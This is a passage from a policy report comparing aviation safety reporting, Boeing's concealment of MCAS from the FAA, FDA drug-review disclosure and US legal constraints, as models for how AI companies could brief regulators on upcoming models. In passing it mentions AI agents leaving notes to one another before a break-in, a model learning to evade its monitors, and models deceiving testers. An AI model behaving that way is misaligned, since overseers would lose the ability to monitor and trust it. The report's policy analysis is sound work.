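Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read every report within five working days. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still on it. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix the problem, such as an airport.

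An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy. It deletes anything else that might identify the people involved, adds selected reports to a public database and destroys the originals. After that, NASA couldn't name the reporter even if the FAA asked. The FAA has promised not to ask, and its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA doesn't let its analysts work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

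### What the reporter gets in return

The FAA can't use a report sent to NASA, or anything it learns from one, to penalise someone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns about a reported mistake another way, such as from a controller, and finds that the pilot broke a rule, the finding stands. But the FAA won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they can prove they sent NASA the report within 10 days.

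Pilots are protected from punishment only if the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot isn't competent to fly. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

The FAA waives penalties only for people who report, so staying silent is as risky as it was before the waiver. This differs from the general leniency that backfired in the disclosure model. Pilots also have no rivals who would benefit from reading their reports.

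### What the reports can and can't prove

Many of the problems ASRS finds are small and specific. In 2023, for example, it sent Los Angeles International Airport an alert about its taxiway markings. The airport replied that the area met the standards but could be hard to make out in bad weather. It promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots wouldn't mistake the area for one that aircraft use. After another alert, the FAA discovered that two of its own charts gave different directions for aircraft to circle near a navigation beacon.

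ASRS can't order anyone to fix anything, but it had issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026. Its reports also contributed to a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

The number of reports is much harder to interpret. ASRS received about 400 a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. There are more flights now, and people can file online, so the 22-fold increase doesn't show whether flying became more dangerous or pilots more honest. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

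Both a rise and a fall in safety reports can be interpreted as good news. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* describes how NASA welcomed the high total for 2023. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* welcomed a fall in reports to a different programme as a sign that members' safety measures were working, though the foundation planned to check whether members had just grown tired of reporting. Either interpretation could be right, but we can't tell from the totals alone.

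A reference entry, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that people often mistake the reports for a statistically valid sample. The waiver probably skews the reports too, because a pilot who expects the FAA to find out about a mistake has more reason to file than one whose mistake nobody noticed. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The case for ASRS therefore rests on the hazards it has exposed and its continued use.

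### Reports and flight data from airlines

Many airlines also run their own reporting schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs, under agreements with the FAA. Employees report to the company, and a committee that usually includes the company, the union and the FAA decides how to handle each report. Over 500 organisations have such agreements, according to Air Facts Journal. The journal also warns that whether pilots are protected depends on the circumstances, and the lawyer Tyler Conklin stresses that the programme doesn't offer blanket immunity.

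The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs one of these schemes for smaller operators. In 2025 it received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events, so it often had more than one account of the same event. The foundation's *ACSF ASAP MID YEAR SAFETY REVIEW* (2026) says its data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much that risk has changed.

Airlines also collect data from aircraft recorders and share it with the FAA. When the data comes from an approved programme, FAA rules bar the agency from using it for punishment except in cases of crime or deliberate wrongdoing. A recorder picks up a steep descent whether or not the pilot mentions it, and many airlines then encourage the pilot to explain what happened. The airline can compare the pilot's account with the recording, and the pilot has less reason to stay silent because the airline already knows that something happened.

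### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

These programmes mainly concern aircraft that are already flying. The Boeing 737 MAX is a better test of whether a company will be candid about an upcoming product.

Boeing began developing the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines made the nose pitch up in a sharp, high-speed turn. No normal passenger flight would include this manoeuvre, but the aircraft had to handle it properly to meet federal standards. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down.

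One part of the FAA decided whether the MAX was fit to fly, and a separate group of specialists decided how much extra training pilots of older 737s would need. Boeing wanted that group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete on a tablet in a few hours. A tougher requirement could have meant training in simulators that cost millions of dollars, making the MAX less attractive to airlines. In December 2014 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, who led the team that dealt with this group, wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, he would get the blame for costing it tens of millions of dollars.

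In June 2015, Boeing told the training specialists that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed turn, as it was originally designed to do. Boeing later extended MCAS to nearly the whole speed range, including the low speeds around takeoff and landing. It told the FAA staff who assessed whether the aircraft was fit to fly about the change, but not the training specialists. Boeing later admitted this in a statement of facts agreed with the Justice Department.

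In August 2016 the specialists provisionally approved Level B, assuming that Boeing would make no significant changes. In November the chief technical pilot noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told them about the change.

They could still have corrected the mistake at that point. But when an FAA specialist asked about the simulator session, the chief technical pilot didn't mention what he had seen. A week after the session he proposed deleting MCAS from the FAA's draft report because it operated outside normal flight conditions, and he repeated the request in January. In July 2017 the FAA published a report that required only Level B and didn't mention MCAS.

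On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose of a Lion Air MAX down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The training specialists learned only after this crash how far Boeing had extended the system. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar sequence, killing 157.

Boeing's 2015 briefing was apparently accurate at the time but became false when Boeing changed the software. An AI executive's account of a half-trained model could go out of date in the same way, and much faster.

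### Delegated oversight and commercial pressure

The FAA relies on some of Boeing's own employees, called authorized representatives, to check Boeing's designs. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) documents four instances in which these employees failed to represent the FAA's interests. In 2013, for example, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed, and the committee had no evidence that he or she told the FAA.

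The committee also learned that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result.

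These employees had reason to be careful. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing was also rushing the whole MAX programme. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and the company cut 2,000 hours from one part of its testing to save money.

The FAA also made mistakes. Its offices didn't share what they knew about MCAS, and the committee concluded that the FAA hadn't asked enough questions. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the manual for flight crews. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign, but the committee couldn't tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

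### Two employees or the whole company?

When Boeing settled with the Justice Department in January 2021, it said the agreement was based on the conduct of two former employees, Inside Defense reported. In the House report, the committee's Democratic staff blamed a wider "culture of concealment".

Boeing admitted only that two employees concealed information from one group at the FAA. This is the company's admission rather than a court's finding about those employees, and a jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud in March 2022. The committee explains more convincingly why the FAA knew so little, since the plan to play down MCAS dates from 2013 and involved other people.

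If the committee is right, an honest spokesman isn't enough to make a company candid. For months, the people responsible for telling the training specialists about the change didn't know about it themselves. The chief executive of an AI company could likewise give an outdated account in good faith if the engineers who had seen a new ability hadn't told anyone senior.

The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction. In 2021 prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the government but agreed to drop the charge if it met certain conditions for three years. Two days before that period ended in January 2024, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. In May prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, according to *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), a Volokh Conspiracy post by the victims' families' lawyer.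 Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms.

In May 2025, prosecutors presented a new deal that required no guilty plea. It included a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for victims' families and $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). O'Connor dismissed the case that November, although he thought the deal did not provide the accountability that public safety required. In March 2026, an appeals court refused the families' request to reopen the case (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026), and in May it declined to rehear the matter (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

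### Why immunity wouldn't have been enough

The FAA can encourage a pilot to report a mistake by waiving the fine. This is a kind of safe harbour, a legal promise not to use information given in a certain way to punish the person who gave it. In November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot had just realised that he had misinformed a regulator. The FAA could have offered Boeing's staff the same kind of protection then, and it might have helped a little.

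But the statement of facts suggests that Boeing's staff mainly feared losing Level B. Requiring more training wouldn't have been a punishment. It might have been the right decision once the FAA knew the facts, and the agency couldn't have ruled it out in advance and still done its job. Officials overseeing AI would have the same problem. They can promise an executive that a frank answer won't lead to a fine, but if the answer shows that a model is dangerous, they may still have to ask for a delay.

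Aviation therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that protection from punishment probably helped staff report past mishaps and existing hazards, and that these reports cost their employers little. A cooperative relationship didn't make a manufacturer candid about a coming product when candour was expensive.

The MAX is only one case, and we know so much about it because two aircraft crashed. Manufacturers may often give regulators bad news about new designs without outsiders hearing about it. The case also doesn't show that a more hostile FAA would have learned more. The FAA could already have refused to approve the MAX, so it had the severe penalties at the top of the pyramid in responsive regulation. It might have discovered the problem just by comparing what Boeing had told different FAA offices. Drug makers' talks with regulators are better evidence of how companies usually discuss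 unfinished products.

### What AI companies share with aviation, and what they lack

| Feature | Pilot reporting to NASA | Boeing describing MCAS | AI executive describing the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A past mistake or existing hazard | A product awaiting approval | A product in training or only planned |
| Main cost of candour | A penalty, which the FAA can waive | More pilot training and fewer sales | A delayed launch and help to rivals |
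| Recipient | NASA, which can't punish anyone | The FAA, which decides what to require | Officials who may restrict the model, or the public |
| Other ways to find out | Controllers and flight recorders | Another office of the FAA | Testing, if the company submits the model |
| Common standards | Detailed flight rules | Defined training levels | Few |

AI companies could use something like ASRS for incidents. Their agents can fail in similar ways, so a warning from one company could help the others, as United's near miss could have helped TWA. For example, other developers would have wanted to hear about the notes that OpenAI's agents left one another before the Hugging Face break-in. NASA notes that railways, health care and cybersecurity have built similar reporting systems.

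Such a system would need a neutral recipient, which AI companies don't have. CAISI doesn't issue penalties itself, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June ban on Anthropic's models. METR is independent of the government, but the FTC may be able to demand its files. NASA can better protect people who report because federal rules forbid the FAA from using ASRS reports to punish people, and because NASA destroys the originals.

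Removing names would also protect AI engineers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots could have written an anonymous report about a missed turn near Chicago, but only a few companies could have trained a model that proves famous theorems. Within the company, perhaps a dozen people would know about a surprising result in the first week. An engineer who reported it would probably worry more about the employer than the government. No agency licenses AI engineers, so officials have no suspension to waive, and protection against dismissal would help more.

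Aviation's common standards make reports much easier to combine. If a controller tells a pilot to stay at 10,000 feet and the aircraft climbs to 10,600, everyone can agree that it left its assigned altitude. AI companies have no similarly settled rule for deciding when a model has deceived its testers, so one company might report fifty cases and another none after seeing much the same behaviour.

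Like Boeing, AI companies do much of their own safety testing. But the FAA gave some Boeing employees a formal duty to represent the agency, and airlines couldn't fly the MAX until the FAA approved it. In the US, the staff who test an internal AI model answer only to the company, which can legally release the model without the government's approval.

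## How drug makers tell governments about products in advance

Drug makers routinely show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their results and safety worries for medicines that are still years from sale, though they tell the public far less. They share this with the agency because they can't sell a drug without its approval, and because its advice can save them from paying for a trial it wouldn't accept. AI companies don't need approval to release a model, so officials who copied the FDA's procedures would probably still learn less than the FDA does.

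### The meetings

A new medicine usually goes through laboratory and animal tests and then three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 mainly checks safety, phase 2 looks for the right dose and signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it on many more patients. Companies can ask to meet the FDA at several points, and guidance from the FDA (2026) sets out what each side should do and by when.

| Stage | Meeting | Main subject | FDA's target for holding it |
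|---|---|---|---|
| Early laboratory work on an unusually novel drug | INTERACT | Which safety tests the drug needs before anyone takes it | Within 75 days of the request |
| Before the first human trial | Pre-IND | Plans for testing the drug in people | Within 60 days |
| Between phases 2 and 3 | End-of-phase-2 | Phase 2 results and the design of phase 3 | Within 70 days |
| Before the company applies to sell the drug | Pre-NDA | What a complete application should contain | Within 60 days |
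| Up to three months after a rejection | Type A | How to fix the problems | Within 30 days |

The company requests the meeting and writes the questions, usually no more than ten. It also sends a package of documents, normally at least 50 days before an end-of-phase-2 meeting. The package summarises the phase 2 results, describes the phase 3 trials the company wants to run and sets out the major safety concerns. It should also disclose whether the company changed a trial's endpoints (the outcomes it set out to measure) partway through. The FDA wants figures, not just a statement that a result was "significant", because its reviewers need them to spot problems the company has missed. If the phase 2 results aren't ready, the agency will probably refuse to meet.

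FDA staff send preliminary answers to the company's questions at least five days before this meeting. If the company is satisfied, it can propose cancelling the meeting, but the FDA may prefer to go ahead because its staff can then ask about doses or safety concerns that the questions left out.

The FDA forbids audio and video recording at these meetings. Someone from the company usually sums up what the two sides have agreed, so they can correct misunderstandings on the spot. The agency then issues official minutes within 30 days, which list agreements, disagreements and next steps but are not a transcript. If the company disputes the minutes and the FDA agrees they need changing, the FDA adds a correction and notes any remaining objections.

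Outsiders see almost none of what drug makers tell the FDA while a drug is under review. The agency has traditionally treated every part of an unapproved application as confidential, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Complete Response Letters for Unapproved Drugs* (2025).

### Why companies speak early

A drug company gains little by hiding a weak result in a meeting with regulators, because it will have to submit its data when it applies for approval, and by then it will have paid for phase 3. A regulator's power to withhold approval isn't enough by itself to prevent concealment, since Boeing also needed approval for the 737 MAX. But a drug company can expect the FDA to analyse the trial data it submits and base its decision on them.

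Companies that ignore the agency's advice also risk having their applications refused. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined the 103 letters in which the FDA refused to begin a full review of applications submitted from 2008 to 2017 because they were incomplete. In 27 of the letters, the FDA pointed out that the company had not followed advice or dealt with problems that the agency had raised beforehand, most often about the design of trials. After a median of about six years, companies had still not resubmitted 37 of the 98 refused applications. The study doesn't show how many companies ignored advice without being refused, so it is only indirect evidence that early meetings prevent failures.

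Following the advice doesn't guarantee approval either. Ascelia Pharma, which makes a contrast drug for MRI scans, had a second group of radiologists reread its trial images after the first group's readings failed to show that the drug worked better. The company says it discussed this with the FDA and used the agency's feedback. The FDA still rejected the drug in 2026, partly because it thought the new readers' training might have biased them.

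BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* reports that in the past two years the FDA has also reversed guidance given by its previous leaders, and that companies working on rare diseases suffered in particular. If a company designs a trial around one official's advice and a successor withdraws that advice, the company has less reason to ask early next time.

### What companies leave out in public

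When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems. Until 2025 the agency kept most letters about unapproved drugs secret, so patients and investors relied mainly on what companies chose to tell them.

Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, compared the letters with the companies' own accounts. They studied all 61 applications for which the FDA's main drug centre first issued a non-approval letter between August 2008 and June 2013. They divided the letters into 687 statements and looked for each one in the company's press release.

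The press releases matched only 93 of the statements, or 14%. Companies issued no press release for 11 letters, and 13 releases matched nothing in the letter. Even on the most important subjects, the releases matched just 16% of statements about whether the drug worked and 15% of those about safety.

The overall figure is a little unfair to companies, because nobody expects a press release to repeat every technical point in a regulator's letter. But some omissions are hard to excuse. In 32 letters, the FDA called for a new clinical trial to settle a question about safety or effectiveness, and in 13 of those cases the company didn't mention it. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who had taken the drug, but only one company included this in its press release.

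Companies disclosed even less about the refusals that Chahal and colleagues studied. They disclosed only 16 of the 103 letters, and 5% of the FDA's reasons. Companies with shares traded in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 letters, while private companies disclosed one of 35, and the company that disclosed it was preparing to sell shares. The researchers searched stock-market filings, which private companies rarely make, and this may partly explain the difference. Still, the difference suggests that outsiders might hear a little more from Anthropic now that investors can trade its shares.

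FDA employees carried out both studies, so they could read letters that outsiders couldn't. The agency has an interest in showing that companies' accounts are incomplete, but the finding that companies left out trials and deaths doesn't depend much on how the researchers counted. The studies show that a company can have a detailed, frank exchange with its regulator while telling the public very little, so someone judging an AI executive's candour can't assume that officials have heard only what the company has announced. The studies don't measure how much companies volunteered to the FDA, because the letters contain the agency's own conclusions.

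Companies can usually mislead people in this way without lying. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) quotes Gabriela Lenarczyk, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, as saying that companies' statements "may be accurate but are, unsurprisingly, selective". Such statements can still fail the second test of candour.

### When the FDA published its letters

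In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters in a public database. This changed little, because all the drugs had since been approved and most of the letters were already available elsewhere, as Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*.

In September the FDA published 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new letters promptly, with trade secrets removed but companies' names left in. About two dozen of the published letters revealed applications that the public hadn't known about, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved drugs and biologics*.

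Companies now had to assume that anyone could compare their announcements with the FDA's letters. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warned that investors could use any differences in lawsuits. It recommended that companies use precise language and avoid appearing to minimise the FDA's concerns.

Some companies did become more open. Disc Medicine published the FDA's rejection letter when it announced the decision in February 2026, and BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* describes this as a break with the industry's usual practice. Ascelia at first revealed only that the FDA wanted more clinical data and product documentation. Days after the agency posted the letter, the company published a longer account that answered the criticism of its image readings. PharmaVoice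 contrasts this with Galderma, which was seeking approval for a rival to Botox. The FDA redacted Galderma's letter so heavily that the company's announcement was more informative.

These are only a few examples. A better test would repeat Lurie and colleagues' comparison on letters sent after September 2025 to see whether companies now mention more than 14% of the FDA's points.

The FDA has been inconsistent about publishing its rejection letters. Arnold & Porter argued that the policy appeared to break the agency's own confidentiality rules. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to give companies advance notice and let them propose redactions. The FDA stopped publishing letters that month, then released 14 more on 10 July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*. On 2 October, the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger*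 (2026) listed the letters first in its plans for greater openness. Six weeks later, the agency appeared to have paused publication again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

Redaction is also slow. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, considered publishing the letters but decided against it. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* quotes his later explanation that the obstacle was the number of staff required, not industry objections.

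Europe's approach is more settled. When the European Medicines Agency refuses a drug, or a company withdraws one, the agency usually publishes an assessment or a set of questions and answers. Companies must justify the redactions they want, and the agency makes the final decision. Craven reports that Lenarczyk and her co-authors want the FDA to set a deadline for publication and add a short, neutral summary when redactions make a letter unreadable.

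A body that tests AI models could publish a similar summary after each release, so the public could compare it with the company's claims. But this would be riskier for AI officials than for the FDA. A drug company that dislikes publication still has to submit its data if it wants to sell the drug, whereas an AI company could show the testers less.

### UK PharmaScan

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) wants to know about future medicines because it will have to pay for them and find staff to provide them. Companies enter details of their unreleased products in UK PharmaScan, a confidential database. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Introducing new medicines in the NHS in the UK* (2025), companies start doing this three years before a medicine becomes available in Britain or when phase 3 trials begin, whichever is earlier, and continue until the medicine is available.

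The NHS uses the entries to plan budgets and services. NICE, the body that judges whether medicines are worth their cost, uses them to schedule its evaluations. Long before regulators approve a drug given by drip in hospital, for example, the NHS can start working out how many nurses and treatment rooms it will need.

Companies have commercial reasons to take part. UK PharmaScan's website promises that early planning leads the NHS to adopt medicines faster. Registration also helps a company use a new route in which the medicines regulator and NICE decide at the same time. Companies that want to use it should register at least three years before they apply for approval, according to pharmaphorum's *New medicines review process under NHS 10-Year Plan emerges*. The industry's trade association backs a planned replacement for the database, according to ScotlandIS's *Informed Solutions Appointed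 to Lead Discovery Phase for UK PharmaScan 2.0*, so companies presumably find the database useful or at least tolerable.

It is hard to judge how well PharmaScan works, because there seems to be no public audit of how complete or timely its entries are. The people who forecast new medicines for the NHS also use other sources. The Specialist Pharmacy Service, which does some of this forecasting, lists commercial databases among them. These can help forecasters notice when a company has left out a product or given an unlikely launch date.

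An AI testing body needs something more like PharmaScan than the FDA's meetings. PharmaScan exists to help the NHS prepare, so a company can enter a product without asking anyone to judge it. An AI version might list each model in training, its expected release date and the dangerous abilities the company plans to test for. If three companies expected to release strong biology models in the same month, CAISI could see this and hire biologists in time.

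The incentive would be weaker for AI companies, though. The NHS is such a large customer that few drug makers would want to surprise it, but the leading AI companies sell to businesses and consumers all over the world, and no single government is nearly as important to them. A government could still offer faster purchasing to companies that register early, similar to the easier route to federal contracts that OpenAI asked for in 2025.

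### Warnings about drug shortages

American drug makers also tell the FDA when they expect to run short of a medicine. For years, federal law required six months' notice only when the sole maker of certain critical drugs planned to stop producing them. Other warnings were voluntary. In October 2011, after a rise in shortages, President Obama ordered the FDA to seek wider reporting, and the agency wrote to manufacturers asking for more notice. The FDA later reported that notifications had increased about sixfold.

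Congress made much of this a legal duty in July 2012. The law covered every maker of life-supporting drugs and some other important medicines, and it applied to interruptions in supply as well as permanent withdrawals. Companies had to give six months' notice or, if that was impossible, tell the FDA as soon as they could. The law set no fine for companies that failed to do so. Instead, the FDA sends the company a letter and publishes it.

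The sixfold rise came before the new duty, so companies were evidently able to report much more than they had been. But they were answering a president's public request while Congress was considering legislation, and we can't tell how many would have kept reporting without the law. As with the 2021 request to chip makers, voluntary reporting worked when the government might soon have made it mandatory.

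Shortage notices are a better template for reporting AI incidents and scheduled events than for forecasting what a system will be able to do. A drug maker knows when it plans to close a production line, and an AI company knows when it plans to start a training run or give a new model to its staff. Neither can give six months' notice of something it hasn't foreseen, such as contamination in a factory or a model learning to evade its monitors, so the "as soon as they could" clause matters most in those cases.

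### What would work for AI

By the end of phase 2, a drug company has a specific substance, a specific disease and results from patients. Many drugs still fail in phase 3, but the company and the FDA know what they are trying to predict. An AI model changes throughout training and can be used for almost anything. Staff may also find an ability only because someone happens to test for it, as when an Anthropic employee told Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis again. An AI company's early account of a model will therefore need more corrections than a drug company's account of a drug.

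The FDA's timetable is also far too slow for AI. The agency may take 75 days to hold some of its meetings, about as long as GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's flagship. It allows itself another 30 days to issue minutes. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning the public about the model's hacking abilities, so an AI official who followed the FDA's schedule could receive the minutes after the model's release.

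Officials could keep the FDA's order of events for AI companies but shorten the intervals. The FDA meets drug companies when they reach a decision, such as whether to begin phase 3, rather than on fixed dates. Officials might meet an AI company when it starts a large training run, when it first runs a full set of dangerous-capability tests, when its staff begin using the model widely and when it decides whether to release the model. The company could send a few pages of figures two days before each meeting, and the two sides could agree on a written summary before the meeting ends. A single model could reach several of these points between quarterly reports, such as the summaries that California's SB 53 requires.

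Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help the FDA hire reviewers and meet its deadlines, but paying doesn't guarantee approval. AI testing bodies would also need staff and could raise money in the same way. The fee would probably have to be compulsory, because a company that pays voluntarily can threaten to stop.

The FDA's advice, which gives companies a reason to ask for meetings, would be harder to replace. A drug company leaves an end-of-phase-2 meeting knowing better what it must do to sell its product. An AI company can already sell its product, so officials would need to offer something else it wants, such as classified information about attackers or the results of tests it can't run itself. Otherwise, companies might attend out of politeness or fear and share only what they were about to announce.

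## Settle the setting and the legal protections

An executive who doesn't want to describe the next model can point to laws on share trading, competition, trade secrets and national security. Few of these laws forbid a private conversation with an official. They mostly restrict who else can listen and what happens to the notes, so the two sides can settle those points before they meet. But removing a legal risk doesn't by itself make companies talk. Since 2015, American companies have had strong legal protection for sharing information about cyberattacks, yet the number of participants in the government's automated sharing system fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024.

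The rules in this section are American, so an official in London or Canberra would need to check local law as well.

### Share offerings

Anthropic confidentially filed for a share offering on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI followed on 8 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

An executive at a listed company may object that it is illegal to tell one person something other investors don't know. The relevant rule is the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"). It applies when a company's senior people give important unpublished information to fund managers, stock analysts or shareholders who are likely to trade on it. The company must publish the information at the same time or, if the disclosure was accidental, usually within a day.

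Officials receiving a briefing as part of their job aren't on that list, so Regulation FD doesn't stop Anthropic's chief executive from briefing CAISI. The rule matters much more at a workshop where a guest runs an investment fund. The organisers can either leave investors out or ask every guest to sign a confidentiality agreement, since the rule makes an exception for people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. But a researcher who signs can't publish what the executive said.

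SEC rules also restrict what a company can say around its first sale of shares, because its statements could stir up investor interest outside the official prospectus. Lawyers call this the quiet period and often advise caution until 25 days after trading starts, which for Anthropic means mid-December. A company can keep publishing the kind of factual information it already gave its customers, but this exception doesn't cover forecasts before the company lists. A private briefing for officials is therefore much safer during these months than a televised hearing, because nobody at the briefing is being sold shares.

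Both companies kept talking publicly about AI in June. In the week that Anthropic filed, it disclosed in a paper that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. On the day OpenAI filed, Altman and the company's chief scientist proposed an international body with the power to slow AI development. An executive who says a share offering rules out any discussion of risk is therefore being more cautious than either company was. The quiet period could also be the unexplained constraint on the timing of Alpöge's announcement.

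Executives may also fear that investors will sue over wrong forecasts. A 1995 law protects listed companies from such lawsuits if they label a forecast as one and give specific reasons why it might fail. It doesn't protect statements made in connection with a first share offering, or companies that don't yet report to the SEC, so OpenAI can't rely on it until it lists. The law covers forecasts, such as "We expect the model to run laboratory equipment by summer, but training could stall", but not statements of fact, such as "The model ran the equipment last week". Officials lose nothing by inviting executives to use the protected format, because they should want to know why a forecast might fail.

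### Several companies in one room

Competition law is a better reason for refusing to answer, at least when rivals are present. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts can treat an exchange of future plans as evidence of such an agreement. Suppose three developers tell each other that they will launch their next models in September. A company that had planned to rush its model out in July might now wait and keep its prices up for another two months. Customers would lose out even without an explicit agreement.

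An official's presence doesn't make this exchange legal. Sharing progress to keep to a common pace is a particular problem, because agreeing to launch more slowly is the kind of agreement competition law is meant to prevent.

The simplest remedy is to meet each company separately. An official can then tell the others that "several developers expect strong biology models this autumn" without naming them, though rivals may guess who they are because there are so few frontier developers. Joint meetings can still cover dangers and defences if the organisers write an agenda, invite a competition lawyer and keep prices, customers and launch dates out of the discussion. For more ambitious plans, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would object, but the answer may take months.

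Separate meetings also have drawbacks. Executives can't correct each other, and an official can't easily ask one company whether a rival's account is plausible without revealing what the rival said.

### What vendors fear from public forms

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied what companies write when they expect the public to read it. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks companies that sell AI to public bodies to answer 23 open questions about their products, and keeps a searchable public registry of completed forms. The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and examined 39 forms.

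Twenty-one of these forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Twenty-two forms gave little or no relevant information about training data. Vendors were better at explaining what their products were for, which also helps to sell them.

The vendors worried about public-records requests and about rivals. One complained that "everything's FOIAed" (a reference to the federal Freedom of Information Act) and that answers could reach a competitor. Another wouldn't describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". These fears were strongest at small firms without much legal help.

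One official thought a vendor had answered because it felt safe and knew the request "wasn't a 'gotcha'". This is only modest support for approaching vendors in a non-confrontational way, because the explanation came from the official rather than the vendor, and the official conceded that the answer wasn't perfect. Fear also can't explain all the gaps in vendors' answers, since many had built their products on another company's model and didn't know how that company had trained it.

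The vendors interviewed all worked at firms with no more than 200 staff and were selling finished products, so the study is better evidence about public forms than about what OpenAI would tell a federal agency in private.

### What an agency can promise to keep secret

Federal agencies can offer more secrecy than these vendors expected. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. A company can therefore mark its documents as confidential, get a written assurance before handing them over and ask the agency to warn it about any request for them. Federal employees who reveal trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime.

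An agency can't promise that a judge will agree with it, or that a fact will stay exempt after the company has announced the model. It also can't bind Congress. The exemptions don't let agencies withhold records from Congress, and congressional committees can publish what they obtain.

If an agency sets up a panel of executives to give joint advice, a 1972 law on advisory committees may require the agency to open the meetings to the public. Officials can usually avoid this by asking each executive for facts or individual opinions instead of a group recommendation.

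### Contracts and classified information

An AI company may have promised a chip supplier or a customer to keep some information confidential. An official can ask for the information without the partner's name, or give the company time to get the partner's consent. Neither works well if only one supplier could be involved.

Federal contracts have recently become an obstacle to congressional inquiries. In November 2026 President Trump ordered contractors to consult the White House about these inquiries and to withhold any communications the White House considers privileged. Companies that don't comply could lose their contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and plan to investigate government contracts.

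An AI company that sells to the government could cite this order if a committee asked what it had shown CAISI. The committee could ask for the company's own test results instead, since these are harder to portray as confidential White House discussions. The company would still have to consult the White House first. Courts can reject claims of executive privilege, but the model might be obsolete by then.

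Classification creates a similar problem. The June 2026 executive order set up a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered frontier models. According to Rosen and O'Brien in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". An executive might know that a model had crossed the threshold but be unable to tell a legislator's staff. The company's own tests usually aren't classified, so the staff can ask for those results, but they can't compare them with the government's.

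### Compare the settings

| Setting | Who hears | What the asker can use afterwards | What is lost |
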